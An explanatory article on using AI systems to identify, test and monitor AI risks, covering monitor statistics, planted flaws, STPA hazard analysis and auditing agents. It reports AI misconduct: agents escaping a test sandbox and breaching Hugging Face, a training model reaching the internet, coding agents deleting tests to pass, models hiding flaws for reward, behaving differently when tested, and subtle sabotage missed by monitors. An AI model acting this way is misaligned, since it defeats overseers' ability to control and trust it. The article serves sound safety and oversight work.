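# Using AI Systems to Find and Manage the Risks of AI

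## What it means for AI to help manage the risks of AI

AI-assisted risk management is the use of AI systems to find, measure and reduce the harms that AI systems might cause. The company that trains a model is its developer, and usually assesses it too. A developer can have a language model list the ways a new product could go wrong, test the product for those failures, monitor it in use and write up the results. The AI system being assessed is called the target, and sometimes it is the same model as the one doing the assessing.

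The practice is only a few years old. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write questions that might provoke another into offensive replies, and used a classifier to detect those replies. A year later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a much bigger plan for its Superalignment team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That team later collapsed, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, but smaller parts of the plan came into use. Before the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, read their written reasoning and spot attempted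 misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use automatic detectors that need little computing power as a first screen against misuse. By October 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns reward for success), all its frontier evaluations and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

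### The four stages, with a coding agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. Other bodies divide much the same work differently. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists the main variants. The US standards institute NIST uses Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, while an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, uses identify, analyse, evaluate and treat.

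Suppose a company builds a coding agent, a language model that can work for hours reading a code repository, editing files, running commands and installing software packages. The company's own engineers use it first.

**Identification** means finding and describing what could go wrong. The company gives a language model the agent's design documents and permissions, and asks how the agent could cause harm. The model returns a list of possible harms. For example, an agent told to make failing tests pass might delete the tests, install a malicious package whose name looks like a real one, or use a password it finds in a settings file. Engineers remove the implausible entries and add what the model left out.

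**Analysis and evaluation** means working out how likely and how bad each problem is, then comparing the result with a limit. The company can use an auditing agent, an AI system that plans and runs its own tests. The auditing agent builds a few hundred dummy repositories in which deleting a test is the quickest way to finish, and sets the coding agent to work in them. A judge model, which scores another model's output, reads every transcript and marks those where the coding agent cheated. This gives the company a cheating rate for these tests, say 3%, to compare with its limit.

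**Mitigation** covers the controls that reduce the risk. One such control is a monitor, a model or classifier that reads each session while the agent works and alerts a person if a test disappears or a password turns up where it shouldn't.

**Governance** connects this work to decisions and establishes who is accountable for them. A language model can draft the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the agent is acceptably safe for its stated use, or check each claim in a human draft against the test logs, but a release committee still has to sign it. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so an overly favorable draft could get far through the release process before anyone outside the company checks it.

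The stages inform one another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring those evaluations for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intends. Better detection would not have fixed this governance failure, because someone still had to decide where to run the monitors.

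### The case for AI help, and the basic objection

The simplest reason to use AI here is the volume of material to review. If the company's engineers run 10,000 agent sessions a day and a person needs five minutes to read one, reading them all would take more than 800 hours, or about a hundred working days for every day of use. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users.

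Speed is another benefit of using AI for monitoring. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the network's name-lookup settings to reach the live internet. According to the company's account, reported by Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. A weekly sample of transcripts would have revealed the breach only after it was over.

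Experts are also scarce. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many did by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says developers fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" unless AI systems take on safety work themselves.

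The objection is that the helper may share the faults it is supposed to find. If the coding agent treats deleting an awkward test as ordinary housekeeping, a reviewer built from the same model may well do the same and approve the session. Transformer adds that models that help shape their successors could pass on their blind spots, and that "check your work carefully" could gradually become "make your work look carefully checked".

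If two reviewers each miss 20% of real problems and their misses are independent, only 4% of the problems will get past both. If they miss exactly the same problems, 20% will still get past both, and the second reviewer will have added only cost and some unearned confidence. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between.

This is a stronger reason to measure how well AI reviewers perform than to do without them. People also have blind spots, and without an AI reader, most of those 10,000 sessions would go unread.

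### How close the assessor is to the target

How much the two share depends partly on where the assessor comes from. There are four degrees of closeness, from nearest to furthest:

1. **The same conversation.** The coding agent finishes its work and then gets the question whether it did anything it shouldn't have. It has the full context, including whatever reasoning led it to delete the test. Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning also gives a model an incentive to keep quiet about problems in its own work, because admitting them costs reward.
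2. **A fresh copy of the same model.** The weights (the numbers that training sets) are identical, but the copy starts a new conversation and sees only the transcript. It has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. It does have the same gaps in knowledge and the same trained habits.
3. **A related model from the same developer.** This might be an older model, a smaller one or one with special training for review. It will often share training data with the target, and the developer's idea of what good behaviour looks like.
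4. **A model from another developer.** This has the least in common with the target, though perhaps more than one would hope. Bengio and colleagues warn that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

Closeness doesn't explain every missed problem. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 have caught glaring problems that the model failed to flag but identified immediately when they asked it directly. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some problems are missed because nobody asks about them, and asking directly takes little effort, however close or distant the model is.

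Using another developer's model as the reviewer also has drawbacks. That model may be weaker, and a company may not want to send its private code to a rival. An outside reviewer can also lack context, though a developer can supply that separately. According to Diario TI, the reviewer model in OpenAI's monitoring system sees the same context the agent had when it acted. A company that uses a rival's model to review its own agent still writes the instructions and decides what to do with the findings.

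### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Suppose that 50 of the day's 10,000 sessions contain a real problem, and that somebody knows which 50. The company's monitor does this:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real problems that the monitor catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are real problems, here 40 out of 239, or about 17%. About five in six alerts are therefore false, even though the false positive rate is low.

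The cause is rarity. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of sessions with a real problem. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If only 5 in 10,000 sessions are bad, the same monitor's precision drops to about 2%. On a test set where half the cases are bad, its precision is about 98%. A precision figure therefore means very little unless the reader knows how common the problem was in the data used to measure it.

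These trade-offs explain why developers use monitors in sequence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an initial screen of lightweight classifiers, set to catch more problems even though this raises more false alarms, followed by more expensive reviewers that examine the flagged sessions. Internal Codex traffic skips the screen and goes straight to an AI reviewer. Later reviewers can dismiss false alarms but can't recover sessions that never reach them. Suppose a second reviewer in the example keeps 36 of the 40 real problems and only 10 of the 199 false alarms. Precision rises to 78%, recall falls to 72%, and people have 46 sessions to read, which takes under four hours.

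### Planted flaws

All of that assumed somebody knew which 50 sessions were bad, but in real use nobody does. The company can work out precision by checking its 239 alerts by hand, but it can't work out recall, because the 10 misses are mixed in with 9,751 harmless sessions that look just like them.

Rechecking a random sample helps a bit. OpenAI does a further review of a random 5% of what its initial screen clears, NDTV Profit reports. In the example, that would be 488 sessions a day with an average of 0.5 real problems among them, and on about six days in ten the sample would contain none. Over months, rechecking would find more of the missed problems, but only those the next reviewer can recognise.

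A planted flaw is a fault that testers put into a system on purpose so that they know the right answer. For example, the company might write 50 sessions in which an agent quietly deletes a test or copies out a password, mix them into the day's traffic, and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 40 of the 50, its recall on planted flaws is 80%. The company might instead train a version of the agent to sabotage its work and see whether an auditing agent finds out.

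Software testers have long used the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many real faults remain. If a review catches 80% of the planted flaws and also finds 12 that nobody planted, there are roughly 12 / 0.8 = 15 natural flaws in total, so about three are still hidden. This estimate assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because people plant the flaws they can think of. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a target may behave differently when a planted case looks like a test.

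Recall also depends heavily on how obvious the flaw is. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that pre-deployment auditing caught overt sabotage by models but needed people to read transcripts by hand, while automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage. Measuring recall only on blatant flaws would have made those agents look much better than they were.

A past incident can also help test a monitoring system, because what happened is also known. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. It is also a single case, and the one that prompted OpenAI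 to expand the system, so it can't be used to estimate what share of future incidents the system would catch.

### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not assess AI-assisted risk management as a single topic, even in its sections on risk management practices and technical safeguards. It discusses the components separately.

Bengio and colleagues mention automated red-teaming only briefly. They define red-teaming as an exercise in which "a group of people or automated systems" play the adversary to find vulnerabilities, but they do not compare how well the two perform. Their cautions seem to apply to both. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and the results depend on the team's instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available.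 Bengio and colleagues also list continuous monitoring as a mitigation, describing it as an "ongoing, automated process" of observing, analysing and controlling AI systems in use, for which many tools are available.

Elsewhere they list scalable oversight, in which some AI systems oversee others, as a research direction. They judge methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex work to have limited reliability for now, and add that the public doesn't know how much developers use these methods to train the most advanced models. They view monitors more favorably, though monitoring can become unreliable if a developer trains a system against the monitor's scores.

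Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that risk management practices of any kind, with or without AI assistance, work in the real world. They attribute this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They published in February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and before OpenAI expanded its monitors.

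## Listing risks and analysing hazards with language models

Somebody has to think of a risk before a company can test for it or monitor it. A language model can help because its training data covers accidents, complaints and security failures from far more fields than any one team has worked in. It can also list 40 risks in under a minute, but a person then has to read them.

Researchers have built tools for listing risks with language models since at least 2023, when AHA! generated examples of harm for systems that its users described. In 2024, Farsight helped people who were writing prompts for a new application by showing them a branching diagram of whom the application might affect and how. Later tools such as ExploreGen and RiskRAG also listed risks automatically. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reviewed eight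 studies of such tools and found that all the tools assisted individuals and none supported a team's discussion.

### From a description to a ranked list

The usual procedure begins with a written description of the system's purpose, its users, the data it handles and what it may do without asking. For the coding agent in the previous section, that includes its permission to install packages and the settings file that contains a password. A description that lacks detail limits the rest of the analysis, because the model can't identify the risks of a permission it wasn't told about.

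The model uses the description to propose harms, the people they would affect and a scenario for each. The scenario matters most because an engineer can use it to decide what to test and what to block. "The agent pastes a database password into a public bug report and a stranger uses it to copy customer records" is specific enough for this, whereas "data leak" is only a topic. Govers and colleagues similarly advised their workshop teams that "mental health" was too vague as a risk for a chatbot, but that a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough for a developer to act on.

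Next the tool searches incident databases, research papers or the web for evidence relevant to each scenario. It also merges duplicates, which is difficult. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, compare items from two models' lists by their words, and the same calculation works within one list. They drop common words such as "the", count the words that two items share, and divide by the number of different words in the pair. A score above 0.4 is a match. "Agent deletes failing test" and "agent removes failing test" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6 and match. "Agent disables checks so build passes" shares only "agent" with the first of these and scores about 0.13, though an engineer might well group the two. When Tetteh and colleagues compared meanings instead, using a model that turns sentences into numbers, they found 43 to 61 percentage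 points more matches for most kinds of item. Matching too freely is also a problem, because merging two different risks removes one from the list.

Finally, people choose which risks to keep and rank them. A model can suggest an order, and some researchers ask models for numerical estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares models' estimates of AI-assisted hacking with those of human expert panels. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models can reason about how severe a hazard is, and think the models are better suited to suggesting what can go wrong.

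### One system, 23 models

The choice of model makes a large difference. In *From Output to Process*, Morozumi and Hayashi (2025) gave 23 language models the same task and checked the results against problems that had actually occurred.

The study used CrossConnect, a system that matched participants in a project run with a Japanese television broadcaster to encourage people from cities and the regions to exchange ideas. The project had 28 participants and aimed to make 70 pairings over five sessions. A single developer ran the system from a home office. Software extracted features from people's profiles, an optimisation algorithm chose the pairs, and a language model wrote a reason for each match. The developer sent the results to the broadcaster in a spreadsheet. Internal incident reports and emails recorded problems, including a bug that left some people with few or no matches in one of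 the five rounds. The models in the study had probably not seen these internal records in training, which is a strength of the design.

Every model received the same prompt, which described the system and asked for 25 possible incidents specific to it. The prompt listed six themes to consider: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Each model did the task three times, for a total of 1,725 scenarios, and one expert scored them all. A scenario was a "hit" if it described a recorded incident. It was unusable if it contradicted the system description, was too vague to act on, or described an ordinary IT risk unrelated to the AI's work. The hit rate is the share of a run's 25 scenarios that were hits, averaged over the three runs.

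| Model | Rank | Hit rate | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 1 | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 16.0% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 23 | 9.3% | 50.7% |

The middle model scored 37.3%. Some models were also erratic. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's hit rate across its three runs was half its average, compared with 7% of the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Morozumi and Hayashi also measured the range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and density of technical terms in the models' writing, but none had a meaningful correlation with the hit rate.

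They think the way the models reasoned explains the result. They could read reasoning logs for eight models and saw three approaches. Some models broke the description into people, data flows and components, then asked what could go wrong with each. Others started from a list of risk categories and looked for something in the system to put under each one. The rest brainstormed general dangers such as malware, then tried to fit them to the system. Averaging the published hit rates by approach gives about 47% for models that broke down the description, 38% for those that started from categories and 22% for those that brainstormed.

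This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The other 15 models had no logs, so the expert inferred their approach from their answers. The expert took specific answers as a sign of good reasoning, but specific answers are also more likely to be hits. Morozumi and Hayashi acknowledge this risk of circularity. There are also exceptions: they classed Claude Sonnet 4, which came third, as starting from categories, and Llama 4 Maverick, which came fourteenth, as taking the system apart. A better test, which they suggest as future work, would be to tell a weak model to take the system apart first and see whether its hit rate goes up.

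The scoring also relied on one person's judgement. When the expert rescored a tenth of the scenarios three months later, the new hit labels matched the old ones 98.8% of the time, which is evidence of consistency but not of correctness. Some of the expert's decisions look debatable. The expert ruled out a scenario about the developer's insecure home Wi-Fi as a generic IT risk, yet Morozumi and Hayashi praise another model for raising malware on the developer's home PC. The expert also rejected a scenario in which CrossConnect suggested a closed or dangerous venue, on the grounds that choosing venues wasn't its job, although the prompt had listed "location" among the matching results.

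The ranking is based on only one system, described in Japanese, and on models that are now at least a year old, so it is of little use to a company choosing a model today. The sixfold difference between the best and worst models is more useful, because it is a reason to try several models on a system whose failures the company already knows.

### Precision, hit rate and unknown risks

Morozumi and Hayashi's hit rate counts matching scenarios, so a model that described the same pairing bug in 25 different ways would score 100%. A company would probably also want to know how many of its past incidents the scenarios cover.

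Suppose a model proposes 40 risks for the coding agent, and engineers judge 25 of them relevant. The precision of the list is 25/40, or 62.5%. The company also has records of 20 past incidents with similar agents, and the list covers 14 of them. If "hit rate" means recall on known incidents, it is 14/20, or 70%. Morozumi and Hayashi instead define it as the share of proposals that match known incidents. If 16 of the 40 proposals describe those 14 incidents, because two incidents came up twice, the hit rate by their definition is 16/40, or 40%.

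Neither figure measures unknown risks. The 20 incidents are only those that somebody noticed and wrote down. If the agent could also cause serious damage in ten ways that nobody has seen yet, the list might include all ten or none of them, and the hit rate would still be 70%.

Precision doesn't help much either, because it depends on what the engineers recognise as a risk. Nine of the 25 relevant proposals match nothing on record. They might be the most valuable items on the list, or they might only sound plausible. Some of the 15 rejected proposals may also be real risks, since a reviewer could easily have rejected "agents in a security test escape and break into Hugging Face" as far-fetched before it happened.

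The method used earlier with planted flaws can also roughly estimate how many risks are missing, with a human team's separate list in place of the planted flaws. Suppose the team lists 20 relevant risks, 10 of which are also among the model's 25. The model has found half of the team's risks, so the total is about 25 / 0.5 = 50. The two lists together contain 35 different risks, so about 15 are on neither. This assumes that the lists are independent, which they rarely are. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the true number missing is probably higher.

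### Linking each risk to documents

A reviewer would want to know whether any evidence supports the nine proposals that match nothing on record. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that searches for documents that support or contradict a proposal.

LITMUS combines a description of a use with a risk from a standard list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, to form a claim. One example is that unfair discrimination is a risk in speech-command systems for cars. A language model splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the system, and the tool searches the web for each one. It then labels every document it finds as supporting or contradicting the smaller claim, and combines the labels into a probability that the smaller claim is true. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the overall verdict is "supporting"; otherwise,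 it is "contradicting".

Tirupathi and colleagues compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model, on pairs of a system description and a risk. For pairs where the risk was real, they took 200 samples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had a language model rewrite each incident as a description of a system in which nothing had gone wrong yet. No database records risks that *don't* apply, so they had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of that kind. LITMUS and GPT-OSS-120B each judged every pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't.

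| Tool and wording of the claim | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 98.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 99.5% | 26.7% |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 88.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 100.0% | 45.8% |

With the positive wording, GPT-OSS-120B and LITMUS performed almost equally. With the negative wording, GPT-OSS-120B reported risks nearly everywhere, including in almost half of the harmless pairs, while LITMUS reported fewer than it had with the positive wording. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to how the claim is worded. That seems too generous, since its false positives fell by two thirds and its misses rose from 4 to 23.

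LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B by hand and found that only a third had the title of a real paper. Fewer than one in five had the author, year, venue and link all correct. LITMUS takes its sources from search results, so they exist, but their relevance is less certain. Three experts examined 50 of its records. They reached a majority view on whether the text was relevant in 47 cases, and LITMUS matched it in 38. They reached a majority view on whether the text supported or contradicted the claim in 49 cases, and LITMUS matched it in 42. The experts agreed with one another on that second question only 62% of the time, so the majority view isn't a very firm standard.

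The tool does worst with risks that nobody has documented. If it finds too little evidence to decide, it still returns "contradicting", which a hurried reader could take to mean that someone had investigated the risk and ruled it out. Tirupathi and colleagues point to risks from several AI agents interacting, where the literature is thin and the tool rejects risks that do apply. The tool can also be wrong when evidence is plentiful. One incident in the database concerned the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions. The anonymised description mentioned only a model that forecasts house prices, and LITMUS found papers about very accurate house-price models and classed the evidence as contradicting the risk.

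Tirupathi and colleagues recommend using the tool alongside experts, who can anticipate hazards that haven't reached the literature.

### AI help in a team workshop

Govers and colleagues studied how people list risks together with AI. They held five workshops with 28 people to design an AI brainstorming assistant, then ten more with 54 people to test it. In the test workshops, teams of four to seven spent an hour and 45 minutes listing an AI product's benefits and risks, along with mitigations for the risks. Six teams worked on a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four worked on a system that monitors and allocates kidneys for transplant. Half the teams working on each product had the assistant, which used GPT-4.1 and appeared beside a shared online whiteboard.

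Most teams used a structured method. In the Futures Wheel, a team writes the product in the middle of the board and works outwards, asking what would happen next and what would follow from that. In Empathy Mapping, the team chooses a person the product affects and writes down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams brainstormed freely. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored each item.

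| Items produced | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: mitigations | 78 | 54 |
| Kidneys: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidneys: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidneys: mitigations | 59 | 29 |

Teams assessing the chatbot with AI listed 48% more items in total than those without it, but only 20% more risks. About half of the extra items were benefits. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase in items, but the counts in their results add up to 138 with AI and 98 without, a 41% increase. The number of risks listed for the kidney system barely changed.

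For the chatbot, raters scored the risks from AI-assisted teams as more plausible (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the other teams) and more severe, but not more novel. For the kidney allocation system, most scores were about the same, though the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product and their mitigations somewhat more effective. Govers and colleagues suggest that people can build on an AI's suggestions when they already understand the subject, and most people know more about chatbots than about allocating kidneys. That may be right, but the study had only one team for each combination of product, method and AI help, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

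Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks people listed were more often long-term or about society as a whole, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. People and the AI seem to miss different risks, which is a good reason to use both.

The timing of the AI's help also mattered. An early version of the assistant posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which one participant called "patronising". The final version gave hints only when asked. Teams mostly used it when they had run out of ideas or time, and they liked having it group their notes and find related real incidents. One participant noticed that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", which sounds like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI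 give hints rather than answers at the start, and help more with sorting and refining later.

People on the chatbot teams with AI also felt less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is odd for a risk assessment unless the participants had been too worried to begin with.

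### STPA, with a coding agent that can merge code

A team brainstorming risks stops when it runs out of time or ideas, and nobody can tell which areas it never considered. Engineers in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries often use more systematic hazard analysis. Analysts using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from the design of a system and ask the same questions about every command within it.

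STPA has a modest record in software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers used it part-time for five months to analyse the reliability of a service. According to Google, finding the defects they identified at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also notes that, in their safety frameworks, developers of the most advanced AI models mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe a systematic method for finding hazards.

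Suppose the company now lets its coding agent merge code, so the agent can add its changes to the main version of the software without waiting for a person.

The analysis starts with *losses*, which are outcomes the company can't accept, such as customers being unable to use the service or an outsider obtaining their data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the main version contains code that hasn't passed a valid test. This hasn't harmed customers yet, but it will if the code is faulty and the company releases it.

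The engineers then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. An engineer gives the agent a task. The agent sends a merge command to the code repository, and an automated test runner tells the agent whether the tests passed. The engineer can also take away the agent's permission to merge.

For every command in the diagram, the engineers ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. An answer that leads to a hazard is an *unsafe control action*. For the merge command, the answers might be:

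| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | An urgent security fix sits unmerged all weekend |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The agent merges a change that breaks the login page |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent merges before the test run has finished |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent merges half of a set of linked changes, and the new code looks for data that isn't there yet |

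The unmerged security fix is easy to miss in an ordinary brainstorm, because people asked how an agent might cause harm tend to think of what it does rather than what it fails to do. It also involves a separate hazard, a known vulnerability left unfixed, which the engineers would add to their list.

The next step is to ask why an unsafe action might happen. For example, the agent may have deleted the login test in the same change that breaks the login page. The test runner correctly reports that all the remaining tests passed, and the agent merges the change. In STPA, this is a *loss scenario*. The test runner and the repository both worked as designed, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would probably miss it.

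Finally, the engineers write a *constraint* that would prevent the unsafe action. Nobody can test "The agent should merge safely," so a better constraint is "The agent must not merge a change until it has passed the tests from the current main version, and a person must approve any change to those tests." The company can build this rule into the repository and then check it by having an agent try to get around it.

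This takes a lot of work even for a small system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with five components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, since there are four questions for each command. With four types of loss scenario for each unsafe control action, there could be 320 in total.

### Having a model fill in the analysis

Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the losses, hazards and control diagram to people and use a language model for the repetitive work of listing unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. They tested this on examples from the official STPA handbook, mainly an aircraft's wheel brakes. They gave GPT-4o the control diagram as an image, the lists of losses and hazards, and some examples of the output they wanted. It produced 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which annotators familiar with STPA labelled.

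They marked 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They marked 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful, one as correct but useless and none as incorrect. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which half or fewer of the outputs were correct. Their own results were better, which could be because they used a newer model or because they gave it the whole diagram.

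The 98% for loss scenarios is questionable, though. The handbook's list of hazards included some from other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data, and the researchers left these in the prompt. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 concerned such hazards, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve one of the listed unsafe control actions. But they had also defined a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't pertain to the system or its environment, which seems to exclude a satellite's data link from an analysis of aircraft wheel brakes.

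In a second test, the model judged whether the hazard and the loss were linked in each of 75 pairs from five systems in the handbook. It found every link in the handbook, so its recall was 100%. Its precision ranged from 50% for a radiation therapy machine to 100% for two of the other systems. Some of the links counted as errors may have been correct but missing from the handbook. For instance, the model linked "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" with physical injury to a patient or nonpatient, and the handbook did not.

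The case study is small, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that the public handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They also measured only the quality of the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, not how many important ones the model left out.

### Does structure make the output easier to check?

Mylius argues that a systematic method lets language models do more of the analysis and reduces the work for experts. This is not an experimental result, but there are good reasons to believe it. STPA requires answers to four questions about each command, so a missing answer is easy to notice, whereas a free-form list of 40 risks doesn't show what has been left out. Each answer is also short and linked to a specific hazard and loss, so a person can check it without rereading the rest of the analysis.

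The satellite scenarios show both the benefit and its limits. All 22 were labelled with a hazard that didn't belong to the brakes, so a simple script could have found them, but the annotators still passed them. Structure also can't help with anything left out of the diagram. If nobody drew the public registry from which the coding agent installs packages, the analysis could fill every cell and still omit malicious packages.

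Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that enforces the structure in code. For every command and each of the four questions, the program creates an empty slot that the language model has to fill with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing links and references to unverified safety standards. If any errors remain, the program won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block. It also logs every call to the model and records which model and instructions it used.

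Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself, reasoning that a program that helps to analyse dangerous systems can also cause harm, for instance by inventing a standard or leaving out a hazard. The control structure includes the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report that goes out with unresolved errors, instructions that change between runs, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the results. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for the system around the model, such as keeping a log and blocking faulty reports. These accompany 21 rules for how the model should write the analysis.

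When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 came up with all eight of the machinery rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules. A weaker pair came up with only three of the machinery rules and 12 of the writing rules. In another test, a model answered 20 prompts designed to provoke bad safety analysis. Adding the 21 writing rules to its instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

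These results need some caution. The score for the tool's self-analysis comes from a program that searches for certain words and phrases, and its agreement with a language-model judge was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tetteh and colleagues also report that the full set of rules seemed to produce a jump in coverage at first, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings. More importantly, the automatic checks mostly test form. They can reject "the system should be safe" as too vague, but they would pass a precise, well-referenced constraint that is wrong.

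A company can look for that kind of error by having a language model criticize the analysis. Once the company has turned its hazards and constraints into a safety case, the model can write *defeaters*, objections that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. For example, if the safety case for the coding agent includes the claim that the repository blocks untested code, a defeater might be that the agent has permission to edit the repository's settings. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite several studies that use language models this way.

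## AI systems that test other AI systems

The company can test whether the coding agent would really edit the repository's settings to get its own code merged. Engineers could build one dummy repository with writable settings and watch what the agent does. To learn how often it edits the settings, and whether a deadline or an angry user makes this more likely, they would need hundreds of variations and someone to read the results. Developers now give much of that work to other AI systems.

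### The testing loop

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that runs most of the testing loop. A person starts by writing a *seed instruction*, a short description of the situation an auditing agent should create and what it should look for. For the coding agent, the person might instruct the auditing agent to pose as an engineer who needs a fix before a demo, include a test that no code can pass, and see whether the target changes the settings without any hint that it should.

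The auditing agent then writes the user's messages, invents the tools, and makes up the output of any command the target runs, so nobody has to build a real repository. After each reply, it can continue the conversation or go back to an earlier point and try something else. At the end, a judge model copies out the important passages of the transcript and scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to quote its evidence before scoring. People read the highest-scoring transcripts and rewrite the seed instructions for the next round.

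The testing AI decides what to do next within a conversation, but people still choose most of the scenarios. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed instruction into many variants.

Most of Petri's components existed before Petri. The 2022 red-teaming work by Perez and colleagues combined an automated tester, a target and an automated judge. In December 2022, Anthropic tested language models with more than 150 evaluations written by other language models. A company can put a fixed set of questions to every new model and compare the scores, but a fixed set doesn't allow follow-up questions when a model gives an odd answer.

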